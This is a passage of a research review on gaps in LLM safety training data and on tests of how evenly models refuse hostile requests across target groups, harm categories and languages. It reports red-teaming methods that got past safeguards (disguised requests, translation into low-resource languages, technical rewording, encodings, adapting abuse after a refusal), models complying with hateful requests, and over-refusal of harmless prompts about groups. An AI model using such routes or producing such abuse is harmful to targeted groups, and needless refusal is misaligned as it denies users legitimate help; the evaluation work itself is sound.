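Chehbouni and colleagues also grouped the prompts in the harmless part by topic, using K-means clustering, which sorts prompts into a fixed number of clusters by similarity of meaning. Only one of the ten clusters, racist language, was mainly about groups of people. The others were theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant prompts.

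Clustering is a poor way to find rare topics. Every prompt must go into one of the ten clusters, so a topic with only a few prompts is grouped with a larger one. For example, the "irrelevant" cluster contains both a question about the noises dinosaurs made and a "Hispanic word of the day" joke that mocks an accent.

Kumar and colleagues sorted the prompts in their filtered data using a fixed list of harms, which makes thin coverage easier to see. Hate, harassment and violence made up 27.4% of the prompts, and illegal activity made up 26.1%. Seven other categories each made up less than 5%, and together they made up 14%. They ranged from economic harm (3.4%) to unqualified professional advice (1.3%) and child sexual abuse (0.9%).

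The datasets that researchers use for testing are uneven too. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) merged the categories of ten earlier test sets into one list. GPT-4 sorted the 3,656 prompts, and four of the researchers read those that didn't fit, adding or splitting categories until they had a final list of 44. The earlier test sets over-represented hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, and under-represented self-harm, crimes against animals and the exposure of personal information. They had over three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. Having too few test prompts on a topic makes failures on it easier to miss, though it doesn't make the model less safe.

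Test sets are also a bad guide to what training data contains. Fraud is common in the ten test sets but makes up only 2.5% of the prompts in the filtered training data that Kumar and colleagues used. Malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of that data, compared with 11.8% of the prompts in the three test sets they chose. A simple classifier could separate the training prompts from the test prompts almost perfectly.

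To correct the imbalance, Xie and colleagues built a new test set of 440 prompts, ten for each category of harm. However, the set is not balanced across the groups targeted. A single category covers insults to social groups, and its published example mocks Christians. Even with the categories for stereotypes and discriminatory behaviour, there are only 30 prompts to cover every group that someone might want to demean.

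### Gaps by language

Safety training data can appear to cover a language and a kind of harm adequately, yet have no examples of that harm in that language. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked these combinations for Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent languages with few, moderate and plentiful resources. They examined 20 datasets and one re-test of existing prompts. Because a multilingual dataset can be good in one language and poor in another, they assessed each language separately, which gave them 25 entries (seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French). They filled in the same 31 fields for each entry, checking claims against the methods in the source paper and, where possible, the released files.

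The table shows the findings for six kinds of harm. "Native" means people wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means native speakers adjusted a translation to local culture.

| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
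| Extremism | None | Native, but partial | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

The cells for self-harm and extremism in Hausa are empty. Neither African language has any native text about self-harm or sexual content. Onuoha and colleagues consider this the most worrying gap, because people often use euphemisms and local idioms for these subjects, which a translation from English would miss. Coded insults pose a similar problem.

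How well resourced a language is doesn't fully explain the gaps. French has no native text about misinformation, but Swahili does, because researchers had collected Swahili and mixed Swahili-English tweets about an election.

Some of the filled cells contain less data than they appear to. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, and the largest, with 101,014 items, is a merger of three earlier collections. For Hausa, one paper describes 986 prompts but its public release has 300, and another project describes 17,150 labelled tweets but never released them. A third project used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 for translation quality. Its Hausa ones scored 66.37, below the project's minimum of 70, but the project released both.

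Despite the title, many of these resources are test sets or collections for detecting hate speech, so the table shows what researchers have made available rather than what any chat model was trained on. One person assessed each entry. Onuoha and colleagues found the datasets through citations and targeted searches, and think they probably missed some. The table also doesn't show which groups the hate speech targets, so a "native" entry could consist mostly of abuse aimed at one or two large ethnic groups.

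### What the counts leave open

Leading laboratories do not publish their current preference data, so Anthropic's 2022 collection may differ greatly from the data it trains on now. Most recent disclosures about safety data come from open projects. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a dataset for training guardrail models, which screen a chat model's prompts and replies. The dataset has 29,048 examples with human labels, about half of them unsafe, and another 5,200 prompts with synthetic refusals. One of the paper's two breakdowns by type of harm omits every category with fewer than 150 examples, so it does not show the rarest ones.

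A label such as "safety preference data" can be misleading. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a set of 481 pairs, of which 465 were usable. Most train a model to prefer a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, and a smaller number train it to prefer a justified refusal over harmful compliance. Counting all 481 as examples of refusing harm would greatly overestimate how much the set trains a model to refuse harmful requests.

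Models now write or score much of the open safety data, including the refusals in *Aegis2.0* and the preference scores in *Rufus-Air*. The leading laboratories have not disclosed how much of their data is synthetic. Synthetic data could help rare groups, because a developer can easily generate abusive requests about every group on a long list. But if the model chooses the targets, it will probably write more about the groups that appear most often in its training data.

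Some researchers infer what safety datasets contain from how models behave. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from several unrelated developers had similar gaps in protection, for example for disabled people. They suspect that safety datasets concentrate on the most publicly prominent groups, but acknowledge that they can't confirm this from the models' behaviour. The models might instead share a gap in their pretraining text, or judges might find some kinds of abuse harder to recognise.

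Even a full count of the categories in safety training data would not be enough to predict how a model behaves. Kumar and colleagues used DPO and their filtered data to train versions of three small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 whose built-in safety training had been removed. On test prompts from categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, the models gave harmful replies 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the other categories. This fits the idea that models are safer on topics that are more common in the training data, but individual categories often don't follow that pattern. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category and had no harmful replies, while unqualified professional advice, the next rarest, had a rate of 42.3%. Illegal activity, the second most common category, had a rate of 21.6%.

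Rare categories differ from common ones in more than frequency. Requests for legal or medical advice often look harmless, while requests involving child abuse rarely do. The earlier safety training may also not have been fully removed, leaving some refusals in place.

The training method also mattered a great deal. Kumar and colleagues trained the same models on the same pairs with a modified form of DPO that moves from easy pairs to hard ones and, between stages, updates the frozen copy the model is compared against. The rate of harmful replies fell to 7.5% for the rare categories and 4.4% for the others. The gap shrank from about 13 percentage points to 3, even though each category had the same number of examples as before.

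## Tests that change only the group being targeted

Counts of training examples don't predict how a model behaves, so researchers also test finished models. They send hostile prompts about many groups and compare how often the model complies. Three large studies reached different conclusions about which groups models protect least, and their estimates of the differences between groups range from tiny to enormous. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their prompts.

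### The same request about 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy ran the most tightly controlled test. They turned 800 short harmful requests from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic safety dataset, into templates like the one for the news report. They filled each template with 21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations, then sent the resulting 32,800 requests to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only the group changes within a template, so the rest of the wording can't explain a difference in refusals.

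| Attribute | Most refusals | Fewest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists, then atheists and Christians |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Sexual orientation | Differs by model | Heterosexual people |

Some nationalities ranked high for refusals in only one or two of the models. GPT-4o often refused requests about Chinese people and Iranians, Llama about Ethiopians and Congolese people, and Gemini about Ethiopians, Turks and Indians. Writing "Jewish people" instead of "Jews" made no significant difference.

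The size of these differences varies a lot between models. Cramér's V, a measure based on the chi-square test, is 0 when the group has no effect on the type of response and 1 when it determines it completely. For gender, V calculated from the published test results is about 0.33 for Llama but only about 0.04 for GPT-4o, the one case where Khorramrouz and Levy found no significant difference. For nationality, V is about 0.23 for Llama and 0.17 for GPT-4o.

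Turning on Gemini's adjustable safety filter hardly changed the model's overall mix of responses. But the chi-square statistics for the four attributes rose by factors of 1.9 to 2.6, so the filter seems to have made protection less even.

Khorramrouz and Levy also combined groups, for example "Mexican transgender men", and tested 24 combinations in 400 of the templates on GPT-4o and Llama. When they paired a group that gets many refusals with one that gets few, the refusal rate was usually close to the higher of the two groups' rates. Adding "transgender" to a nationality or religion often raised refusals considerably, and GPT-4o refused prompts about some combinations more often than prompts about transgender people alone.

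Weak protection for one group can also expose others. Llama wrote the news report blaming Taoists, then adapted it to blame Jewish people when asked. In 500 trials where Llama had refused to write the abuse directly, annotators judged that about 89% of such adaptations succeeded, although some were milder than the originals.

### Disguised requests about 16 groups

Brito and colleagues made the hostility much harder to recognise. Their test set, MiJaBench, contains 43,961 requests in English and Portuguese. A large Qwen model produced each one by rewriting a hateful statement about one of 16 minority groups as a request that disguises what it is asking for. Every group has about 2,000 requests in each language that covers it. The researchers sent the requests to 14 models from 2024 and 2025, and three models judged the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 2,112 replies, the vote matched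 human labels about 90% of the time.

The models resisted only 25% of the English requests on average. The table shows defence rates for some of the 13 English groups. The rates may be off by a percentage point because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Group | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
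| Black people | 67% | 42% | 31% | 54% | 75% | 37% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 64% | 29% | 19% | 36% | 63% | 32% |
| Muslims | 50% | 28% | 22% | 34% | 61% | 30% |
| Jewish people | 39% | 32% | 18% | 41% | 65% | 26% |
| Women | 49% | 16% | 10% | 23% | 54% | 22% |
| Chinese people | 33% | 16% | 12% | 20% | 51% | 19% |
| People with mental disabilities | 37% | 11% | 7% | 12% | 39% | 17% |
| People with physical disabilities | 40% | 10% | 8% | 16% | 38% | 17% |
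| All 13 groups | 47% | 24% | 16% | 28% | 58% | 25% |

Across the 14 models, the median gap between the best- and worst-protected groups is about 25 points. GPT-4o mini has the largest gap, 42 points, between Black people and people with mental disabilities. An earlier abstract of the same research, *The Selective Safety Trap*, put the largest gap at 33 points.

The groups rank in a similar order in Portuguese (the rank correlation is 0.86 across the seven groups that appear in both languages), but the gaps between them are smaller. The defence rate for Black people was 12.3 points above average in English and 4.9 points above in Portuguese, while the rate for disabled people was 8.1 points below average in English and 4.1 points below in Portuguese. Elderly people, who appear only in the Portuguese set, had the lowest average protection there.

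The attacks that Brito and colleagues describe as identical across groups are less closely matched than the 800 templates, because each group's requests come from a separate set of 2,000 hateful statements. If the statements about disabled people happened to be milder, or to sound more like practical advice, models would comply with them more often even if they protected every group equally. The Portuguese statements come from a different collection, which makes an accident of sampling less likely, but both collections are machine-written and could share the same quirks.

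MiJaBench also has no harmless requests, so it can't measure over-refusal. A model that refused every message mentioning Black people would get a perfect score for that group.

### Undisguised statements and the composition adjustment

Al Hasan and Biswas measured both problems in 21 open-weight models. For their results by group, they used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 groups, with roughly 9,700 toxic statements and a similar number of harmless ones for each group. MiJaBench also takes its English statements from ToxiGen, but Al Hasan and Biswas gave the statements to the models undisguised.

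The researchers' composition adjustment gives every group the whole dataset's mix of toxic and harmless prompts:

adjusted rate = P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless)

The invented model described earlier treats two groups identically but has raw refusal rates of 72.5% and 27.5%. If half the prompts in the whole dataset are toxic, its adjusted refusal rate is 42.5% for both groups.

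Al Hasan and Biswas also report Δ, the raw rate minus the adjusted rate, which is +30 points for the first group and −15 for the second. They read a positive Δ as a sign that a model over-protects a group, but this is a mistake. A little algebra shows that

Δ = (toxic share of the group's prompts − toxic share of all prompts) × (refusal rate on toxic prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts)

where both refusal rates are for that group. If a group's prompts have the same mix as the whole dataset, Δ is zero however well or badly the model treats the group. Δ therefore shows how much the mix distorts the raw rate, and the adjusted rates are the ones to compare. On ToxiGen the distortion is small: for Llama-3-8B, Δ ranges from −0.96 points for women to +1.16 for people with physical disabilities. The adjustment also can't correct for toxic statements about one group being more blatant than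 those about another.

Harmful compliance was rare in most models. The exceptions were mainly smaller regional models, such as Airavata, which complied with 8.99% of the toxic statements about people with mental disabilities and 2.58% of those about Asian people. Most of the results don't support Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that models in general protect disabled people less than other groups. Airavata is the only model whose highest rate was for a disability group alone. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, people with mental disabilities had the lowest rate (0.05%) and Jewish people the highest (0.59%). These results also weaken the paper's suggestion that many developers' safety datasets have the same gap in their coverage of disability.

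Over-refusal differed between groups by several percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 11.52% of those mentioning Latino people and 16.32% of those mentioning Jewish people.

Some newer models also refuse harmless prompts about groups. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts in English, while a Gemini model refused none. The same problem occurs with images. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested six vision models on harmless questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, refused 64.7% of the questions about Asian people, while the other models answered them normally.

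### Why the rankings disagree

Llama-3.1-8B took both the ToxiGen test and the disguised test, so its results show how much the type of prompt matters.

| Group | Harmful compliance, undisguised statements | Harmful compliance, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 0.04% | 48% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.05% | 40% |
| People with mental disabilities | 0.06% | 66% |
| People with physical disabilities | 0.07% | 68% |
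| Black people | 0.15% | 44% |
| Chinese people | 0.17% | 69% |
| Jewish people | 0.19% | 61% |
| Women | 0.20% | 55% |

The largest gap is 0.16 points without disguise and 29 points with it. The ranking of the groups also changes, and the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.25 across all 13 groups. For example, disabled people are among the best-protected groups in the first test and among the worst-protected in the second.

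Very large samples are needed to compare rates this close to zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about this many prompts per group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between unsafe-reply rates of 0.05% and 0.20% requires about 8,700 prompts per group. ToxiGen is just large enough, but the comparison between LGBTQ+ people and women still depends on about 5 unsafe replies for one group and 19 for the other. Thirteen groups make 78 pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons raises the requirement to about 20,000 prompts per group.

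The choice of judge matters even more. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first judge marked about 140 replies as unsafe, and the second marked about 1,400. The first judge's 13 rates vary more than chance would explain, but a ranking based on about 140 replies could easily change if the judge counted borderline cases differently.

The disguised test doesn't have this problem. With 2,000 requests per group and rates near 40%, it can reliably detect differences of about four percentage points. Its main weakness is that the requests differ between groups.

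The choice of comparison groups also affects which groups look badly protected. In the template study, which included Canadians and French people, Chinese people were among the nationalities for which GPT-4o refused most. But in MiJaBench, where nearly every group is a well-known target of prejudice, they ranked low, including with GPT-4o mini.

Together, the studies suggest that some models protect every tested group almost completely when the hostility is obvious, and that large gaps between groups appear when it is harder to recognise. The template study is a partial exception, because its requests were undisguised and still produced clear differences. Many were requests for stereotypes, insulting jokes or one-sided articles, which a model could treat as acceptable when the target is a group such as Americans or men.

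Most of these models are now old. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) found that two OpenAI models from August 2025, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote no hate speech about any of 34 groups. However, each group had so few hostile prompts that the test could have missed a failure rate of several per cent. Anthropic's published rates for Claude Fable 5.1 are broken down by policy area and language, so they can't show differences between target groups.

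### Whether larger models are less even

Brito and colleagues also claim that larger models protect groups less evenly. In the Qwen 3 family, the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 points in the 1.7B model to 6.2 points in the 32B model. But the 1.7B model was even across groups only because it resisted so few requests, about 2% whatever the group.

Log-odds are a fairer way to compare models with very different average defence rates. The log-odds of a defence rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so on this scale going from 2% to 4% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. The table shows the gap between the best- and worst-protected English groups on both scales.

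| Model | Best-protected group | Worst-protected group | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 27% | 22 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 33% | 34 | 1.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 3% | 8 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27% | 6% | 21 | 1.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 10% | 32 | 1.87 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 10% | 3% | 7 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 31% | 7% | 24 | 1.79 |

For Gemma, the gap quadruples in percentage points from the smallest model to the largest but grows by only about a third in log-odds. Even that increase is uncertain because of rounding. If the lowest rate for Gemma 3 1B were 2% instead of 3%, its log-odds gap would be 1.80, almost the same as the 27B model's. The same goes for Qwen.

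The Llama result is more solid because its rates are far from zero and the gap grows by about half on either scale. But the Llama models come from three different releases, so they differ in more than size. Overall, there is some evidence that larger models are less even in one family and little in the other two. The gaps in percentage points still matter to the people targeted, since someone who asks Gemma 3 27B for abusive text about disabled people will get it about 90% of the time.

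### Frequency or recognition as a target

The template study's results contradict Brito and colleagues' suggestion that models protect the groups that dominate their training data and neglect the rest, if "dominate" means being mentioned most often. Americans, Christians and men must be among the most frequently mentioned groups in English text, yet requests about them got some of the fewest refusals. Requests about Taoists, who are presumably mentioned rarely, also got few refusals. Llama refused many more requests about Ethiopians and Congolese people than about French people, who are probably mentioned far more often.

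Bahá'ís are an especially useful comparison because their small religion is probably about as rare in English text as Taoism, but Iran has persecuted them for generations. Of the ten religions, models usually refused the fewest requests about Taoists, atheists and Christians, so they generally refused more requests about Bahá'ís than about Christians. This fits the idea that models give more protection to groups they recognise as targets of prejudice. The results for combined groups fit it too. A phrase such as "French transgender women" must be much rarer than "French people", but adding "transgender" tended to raise refusals.

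Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models from 2024 and 2025 for jokes in which a member of one group makes fun of another, then reversed the two groups. On average, four of the models refused 71% of requests for an American mocking a Chinese person and 41% of requests for the reverse. The rates were 52% for a software engineer mocking a janitor and 22% for the reverse. Grok 4, the fifth model, showed much smaller differences for most pairs. Both versions of a request name the same two groups, so how often each group's name appears in training can't explain the difference.

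Kim and colleagues interpret the pattern as a social hierarchy that models have learned, in which mocking people with less power is worse than mocking people with more. Developers may want some of this, since many people make the same distinction. But a model that relies on this distinction could easily fail to protect a rare group that it doesn't classify as vulnerable, and Taoists may be such a group.

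Models can miss attacks even on common groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, filled 421 sentence templates with seven different groups and asked four current models from Chinese companies to classify the sentences as hateful or not. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the difference was 4.4 points. When Hy4 missed a sentence about women, it often described the sentence as personal dislike of an individual, but it typically described the same sentence about transgender people as an attack on a protected group.

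The researchers then added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women didn't shrink significantly. The definition omits immigration status, and with it Hy4 missed more of the hateful sentences about immigrants, sometimes explaining that immigrants weren't on the list. Classifying a sentence is a different task from refusing a request, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer. Even so, the results show that a model can have detailed knowledge of a group and still fail to treat hostility towards it as group abuse.

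Recognizing a group as vulnerable doesn't fully explain how well models protect it either. All the models in the joke study except Grok 4 refused jokes by able-bodied people about physically disabled people 48 to 64 percentage points more often than the reverse. They evidently treat disabled people as vulnerable, yet disabled people were among the worst-protected groups in MiJaBench. The disguises may hide abuse of disabled people better than abuse of other groups, or the statements behind those requests may be milder.

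The hardest alternative to rule out is that models protect a group more when it appears more often in safety data as the target of abuse. People tend to write safety examples about prejudices they already know, so the groups that models recognise as targets probably also have the most examples. In the Anthropic data that Chehbouni and colleagues audited, "Jewish" and "Muslim" appeared more often among the red-teaming prompts, and these two religions also had the most refusals in the template study. That fits both explanations, and none of the studies that compared groups measured how often each group appears in the tested models' safety data.

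The results for janitors and Congolese people are some evidence for recognition, because safety datasets are unlikely to contain many attacks on either group. Models may have learned more broadly from pretraining text who is vulnerable, although they could still miss forms of prejudice that English text discusses less, such as caste discrimination. A more direct test is to remove a group's examples from the safety data and retrain, as Brito and colleagues did for one group with a small model. This changes the number of examples but not what the model learned about prejudice in pretraining.

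## Tests on rare kinds of harm and less-used languages

Safety data covers kinds of harm and languages as unevenly as it covers target groups, and models fail more often on some of those it covers least. But rarity alone doesn't reliably predict where they fail. A model may answer a dangerous request because its developer permits the topic or because it fails to recognize the danger. It may also seem safe in a language only because it can't follow the request.

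### Which kinds of harm models refuse

A model's overall score on a safety test depends on the test's mix of topics. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) presents M-ALERT, a test of about 15,000 harmful requests in 32 categories, each in five languages. Leaving out two categories on which models do badly, cannabis and propaganda, raised the overall scores by about 2%. Leaving out hate speech, which models handle well, lowered them by more than 2%.

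SORRY-Bench avoids this problem because its 44 categories are all the same size. But each category has only ten requests, so the results for any one model are imprecise. If a model fulfils two of the ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. Averages over many models are steadier, but they still depend on the same ten requests.

In 2024 Xie and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench on 56 models. The models refused most often in the categories of harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, where they fulfilled 9% to 11% of requests on average. In eight of the 44 categories, they fulfilled at least half of requests on average. Most models readily gave legal advice, for example, although Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for it.

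These results don't closely follow how often earlier test sets covered a topic. The three most refused categories include none of the topics that those sets over-represented, such as fraud and hacking. Eight models, including several from Mistral, fulfilled more than half of all requests and more than half of those about fraud. Developers' policies are a more likely explanation than neglect for models' failures on legal advice, although few earlier test sets included it. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics, which earlier GPT models had usually refused. OpenAI had just published rules that allow such advice but forbid erotica, and GPT-4o still refused all ten requests for explicit sexual content.

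M-ALERT shows more clearly how models handle self-harm, one of the rarest topics in the earlier test sets. The table shows how often five models released in 2024 and early 2025 gave safe replies to English requests.

| Kind of harm | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Command R | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 61% |
| Hate against ethnic groups | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 79% |
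| Hate against disabled people | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 72% |
| Tax crime | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Tobacco | 88% | 94% | 97% | 81% | 70% |
| Cannabis | 90% | 92% | 87% | 75% | 44% |
| Propaganda | 74% | 77% | 55% | 35% | 51% |

Four of the five models handled suicide about as safely as tax crime, so how rarely earlier tests covered a topic doesn't predict failure here. The weak categories, such as cannabis and propaganda, are those where people disagree about what a model should refuse. Cannabis is legal in some countries, and the propaganda category includes requests for fake news articles about politicians. One reply counted as unsafe was a spoof in which Donald Trump declares himself the greatest burger connoisseur of all time.

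*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with 400 openly harmful requests, over half of them newly written about Nigeria. In English, the models refused 52% of requests for dangerous or illegal instructions and gave harmful replies to 27%. Hate and abuse had the lowest rate of harmful replies, at 22%. In Nigerian Pidgin, cultural stereotypes had the highest rate, at 44%. That category is broad because it also included overly flattering generalisations about an ethnic group, which a model could easily fail to recognise as harmful.

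Newer models are not always safer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service reduced the problem.

### Not knowing and not refusing

A model can fail on a rare topic for two different reasons. The first is missing knowledge, which *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with two similar drug names. Acetaminophen is paracetamol, an ordinary painkiller, while acetomorphine is an obscure name for heroin. A model that has never learned the second name might discuss the drug as if it were a headache remedy, even if it reliably refuses requests about heroin.

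The second reason is that the model can identify the harm but hasn't learned to refuse. It may be able to explain why a poem mocking a colleague's stammer would be cruel, and still write one on request. Asking the model about the harm in a separate conversation is a simple way to distinguish this from a lack of knowledge. If it can't explain what acetomorphine is, it lacks knowledge, but if it can and still helps a user misuse the drug, the gap is more likely in its safety training.

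Adding more safety data affects the two problems differently. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024, on about 260,000 ordinary examples mixed with varying amounts of safety data. For requests with harmful intent, such as insults and manipulation, the share of safe replies rose quickly, but adding more than about 3,000 examples of this type helped little. For requests that are dangerous because of a particular fact, such as the meaning of a slur, safety kept improving as the number of examples grew. This fits the idea that a model can learn a general rule about intent from fairly few cases, but has to learn dangerous facts one at a time.

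After training with the researchers' best method, the model still gave safe replies to only 73% of the requests that depended on facts. When the researchers let it look up information and review its own answers, the figure rose to 90%. On requests that combined a dangerous fact with harmful intent, the rate of safe replies rose only from 88% to 91%. Missing knowledge was therefore probably a large part of the problem, although the review step may also have helped, since the researchers added lookup and review at the same time.

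Unusual wording can also weaken refusals when a model understands the request. Xie and colleagues rewrote their requests with technical terms, and all eight models they tested this way fulfilled more of them, by 8 to 19 percentage points. The share that GPT-4o fulfilled rose from 30% to 49%. It could presumably understand the technical versions, since a request counted as fulfilled only if the reply gave substantial help.

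### Differences between languages

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail in other languages comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach, who in 2023 translated harmful English requests and gave them to GPT-4. Translation into languages with little training data raised the rate at which requests got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the rate stayed below 15% for languages with plenty of data.

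Later models varied much more. Xie and colleagues translated their 440 requests into five languages, and the table shows the share that four of the models fulfilled.

| Model | English | Malayalam | Tamil | Marathi | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% | 31% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 60% | 55% | 49% | 28% | 27% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 73% | 74% | 78% | 31% | 26% |
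| Mistral 7B | 67% | 9% | 18% | 39% | 70% | 74% |

Gemma and Llama could use Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi well enough to help with harmful requests, but refused far fewer of these requests than in English. Mistral handled the three languages poorly, which is the only reason it looks much safer in them than in English. GPT-4o was about equally safe in all six languages, so the gap can be avoided.

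The same thing happened when Xie and colleagues encoded the requests. Most models couldn't decode them and replied with nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o could read two of the four codes, and it fulfilled 42% and 46% of the requests in those codes instead of 30%.

M-ALERT compares the safety of models' replies in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, which models generally understand well. English was the safest of the five languages for Llama 3 8B, Aya 23 and Command R, but the least safe for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small. Some of the largest gaps affect a single category. Llama 3 8B replied safely to every English request about tax crime but to only 68% of the Italian ones, and to between 93% and 99% in the other three languages. On propaganda, Llama 3.1 8B was less safe in English, with 55% safe replies compared with 97% in German.

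Friedrich and colleagues checked examples by hand and ruled out bad translations and judge-model errors as causes. They blame shortcomings in particular languages' safety data. That explanation is plausible for tax crime in Italian but less so for propaganda, because developers probably have more safety data in English than in German.

Friedrich and colleagues also found that models often reply safely to a request in one language and unsafely to the same request in another. QwQ-32B, for instance, was 97% to 98% safe in each of the five languages, but its five replies to a request were all safe or all unsafe only 89% of the time. They argue that agreement should be close to 100%, but they generated the replies with random sampling, so even two English replies to the same request could differ. If QwQ's failures in the five languages were unrelated, all five replies would be safe about 89% of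 the time (0.971 × 0.976 × 0.979 × 0.983 × 0.981). The failures therefore seem to be scattered at random rather than concentrated on requests that are difficult in every language.

*Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, August 2026) also reports a cross-lingual safety gap, but it measures stereotypes instead of refusals. Bhatnagar gave six small open models sentences about Indian social groups, each with a word missing. The bias score for each sentence is the average log-probability per token of a stereotyped completion minus that of the opposite completion, or zero if the difference is negative. A score of 1.4 means that the model gives tokens in the stereotyped completion about four times the probability of those in the opposite one, on average.

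The average scores were 1.46 in Bengali, 1.41 in Hindi, 1.40 in English, 1.39 in Marathi, 1.38 in Tamil and 1.30 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Bhatnagar concludes that English prompts produce the least bias and attributes this to safety training, but three of the other five languages have lower averages. The paper's significance tests put English below all five. Bhatnagar may have run them on the scores before negative values were set to zero, which would explain the contradiction. Either way, the differences are small, and one of the six models is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before safety training of this kind was common.

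Bhatnagar also tested four embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The stereotypes in these models were strongest in English. Embedding models don't answer requests, so this result can't show whether refusals carry over between languages.

### Separating comprehension from safety

A low rate of harmful replies in a language can mean that the model is safe or that it didn't understand the requests. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests with open-ended replies often confuse safety failures with basic grammar failures. Refusal counts can also mislead. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a study of 12 Indian languages in which requiring replies in a fixed data format increased refusals without preventing harmful answers.

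Anyanwu and colleagues dealt with this by having native speakers judge comprehension and harm separately. They translated their 400 requests into Yoruba, which has about 42 million speakers, and Nigerian Pidgin, which shares many words with English. For each language, two annotators scored 120 replies from each model, and a third person settled disagreements.

| Model | Language | Understood the request | Refused | Gave a harmful reply |
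|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | English | 50% | 47% | 18% |
| | Yoruba | 72% | 1% | 41% |
| | Pidgin | 55% | 37% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | English | 99% | 34% | 13% |
| | Yoruba | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| | Pidgin | 87% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 74% | 38% | 16% |
| | Yoruba | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| | Pidgin | 68% | 36% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 98% | 69% | 13% |
| | Yoruba | 92% | 55% | 6% |
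| | Pidgin | 98% | 67% | 12% |

Qwen3 gave the fewest harmful replies in Yoruba, but this isn't evidence of safety, because it understood only 8% of the requests and refused almost none. GPT-4o mini understood most of them, almost never refused, and gave harmful replies more than twice as often as in English, which looks like a real gap in safety training. Gemini understood both Nigerian languages well and was about as safe in them as in English. Aya 101, which Cohere trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests, so including a language in training doesn't guarantee that a model will understand it.

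The English comprehension scores are unreliable, though. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only half of the requests, which can't be right. It refused 47% of them, and the annotators probably marked many of those refusals as showing no understanding. They evidently didn't do this for Gemini, which refused even more often and scored 98%. The Yoruba scores should be more reliable because most models refused almost nothing in Yoruba.

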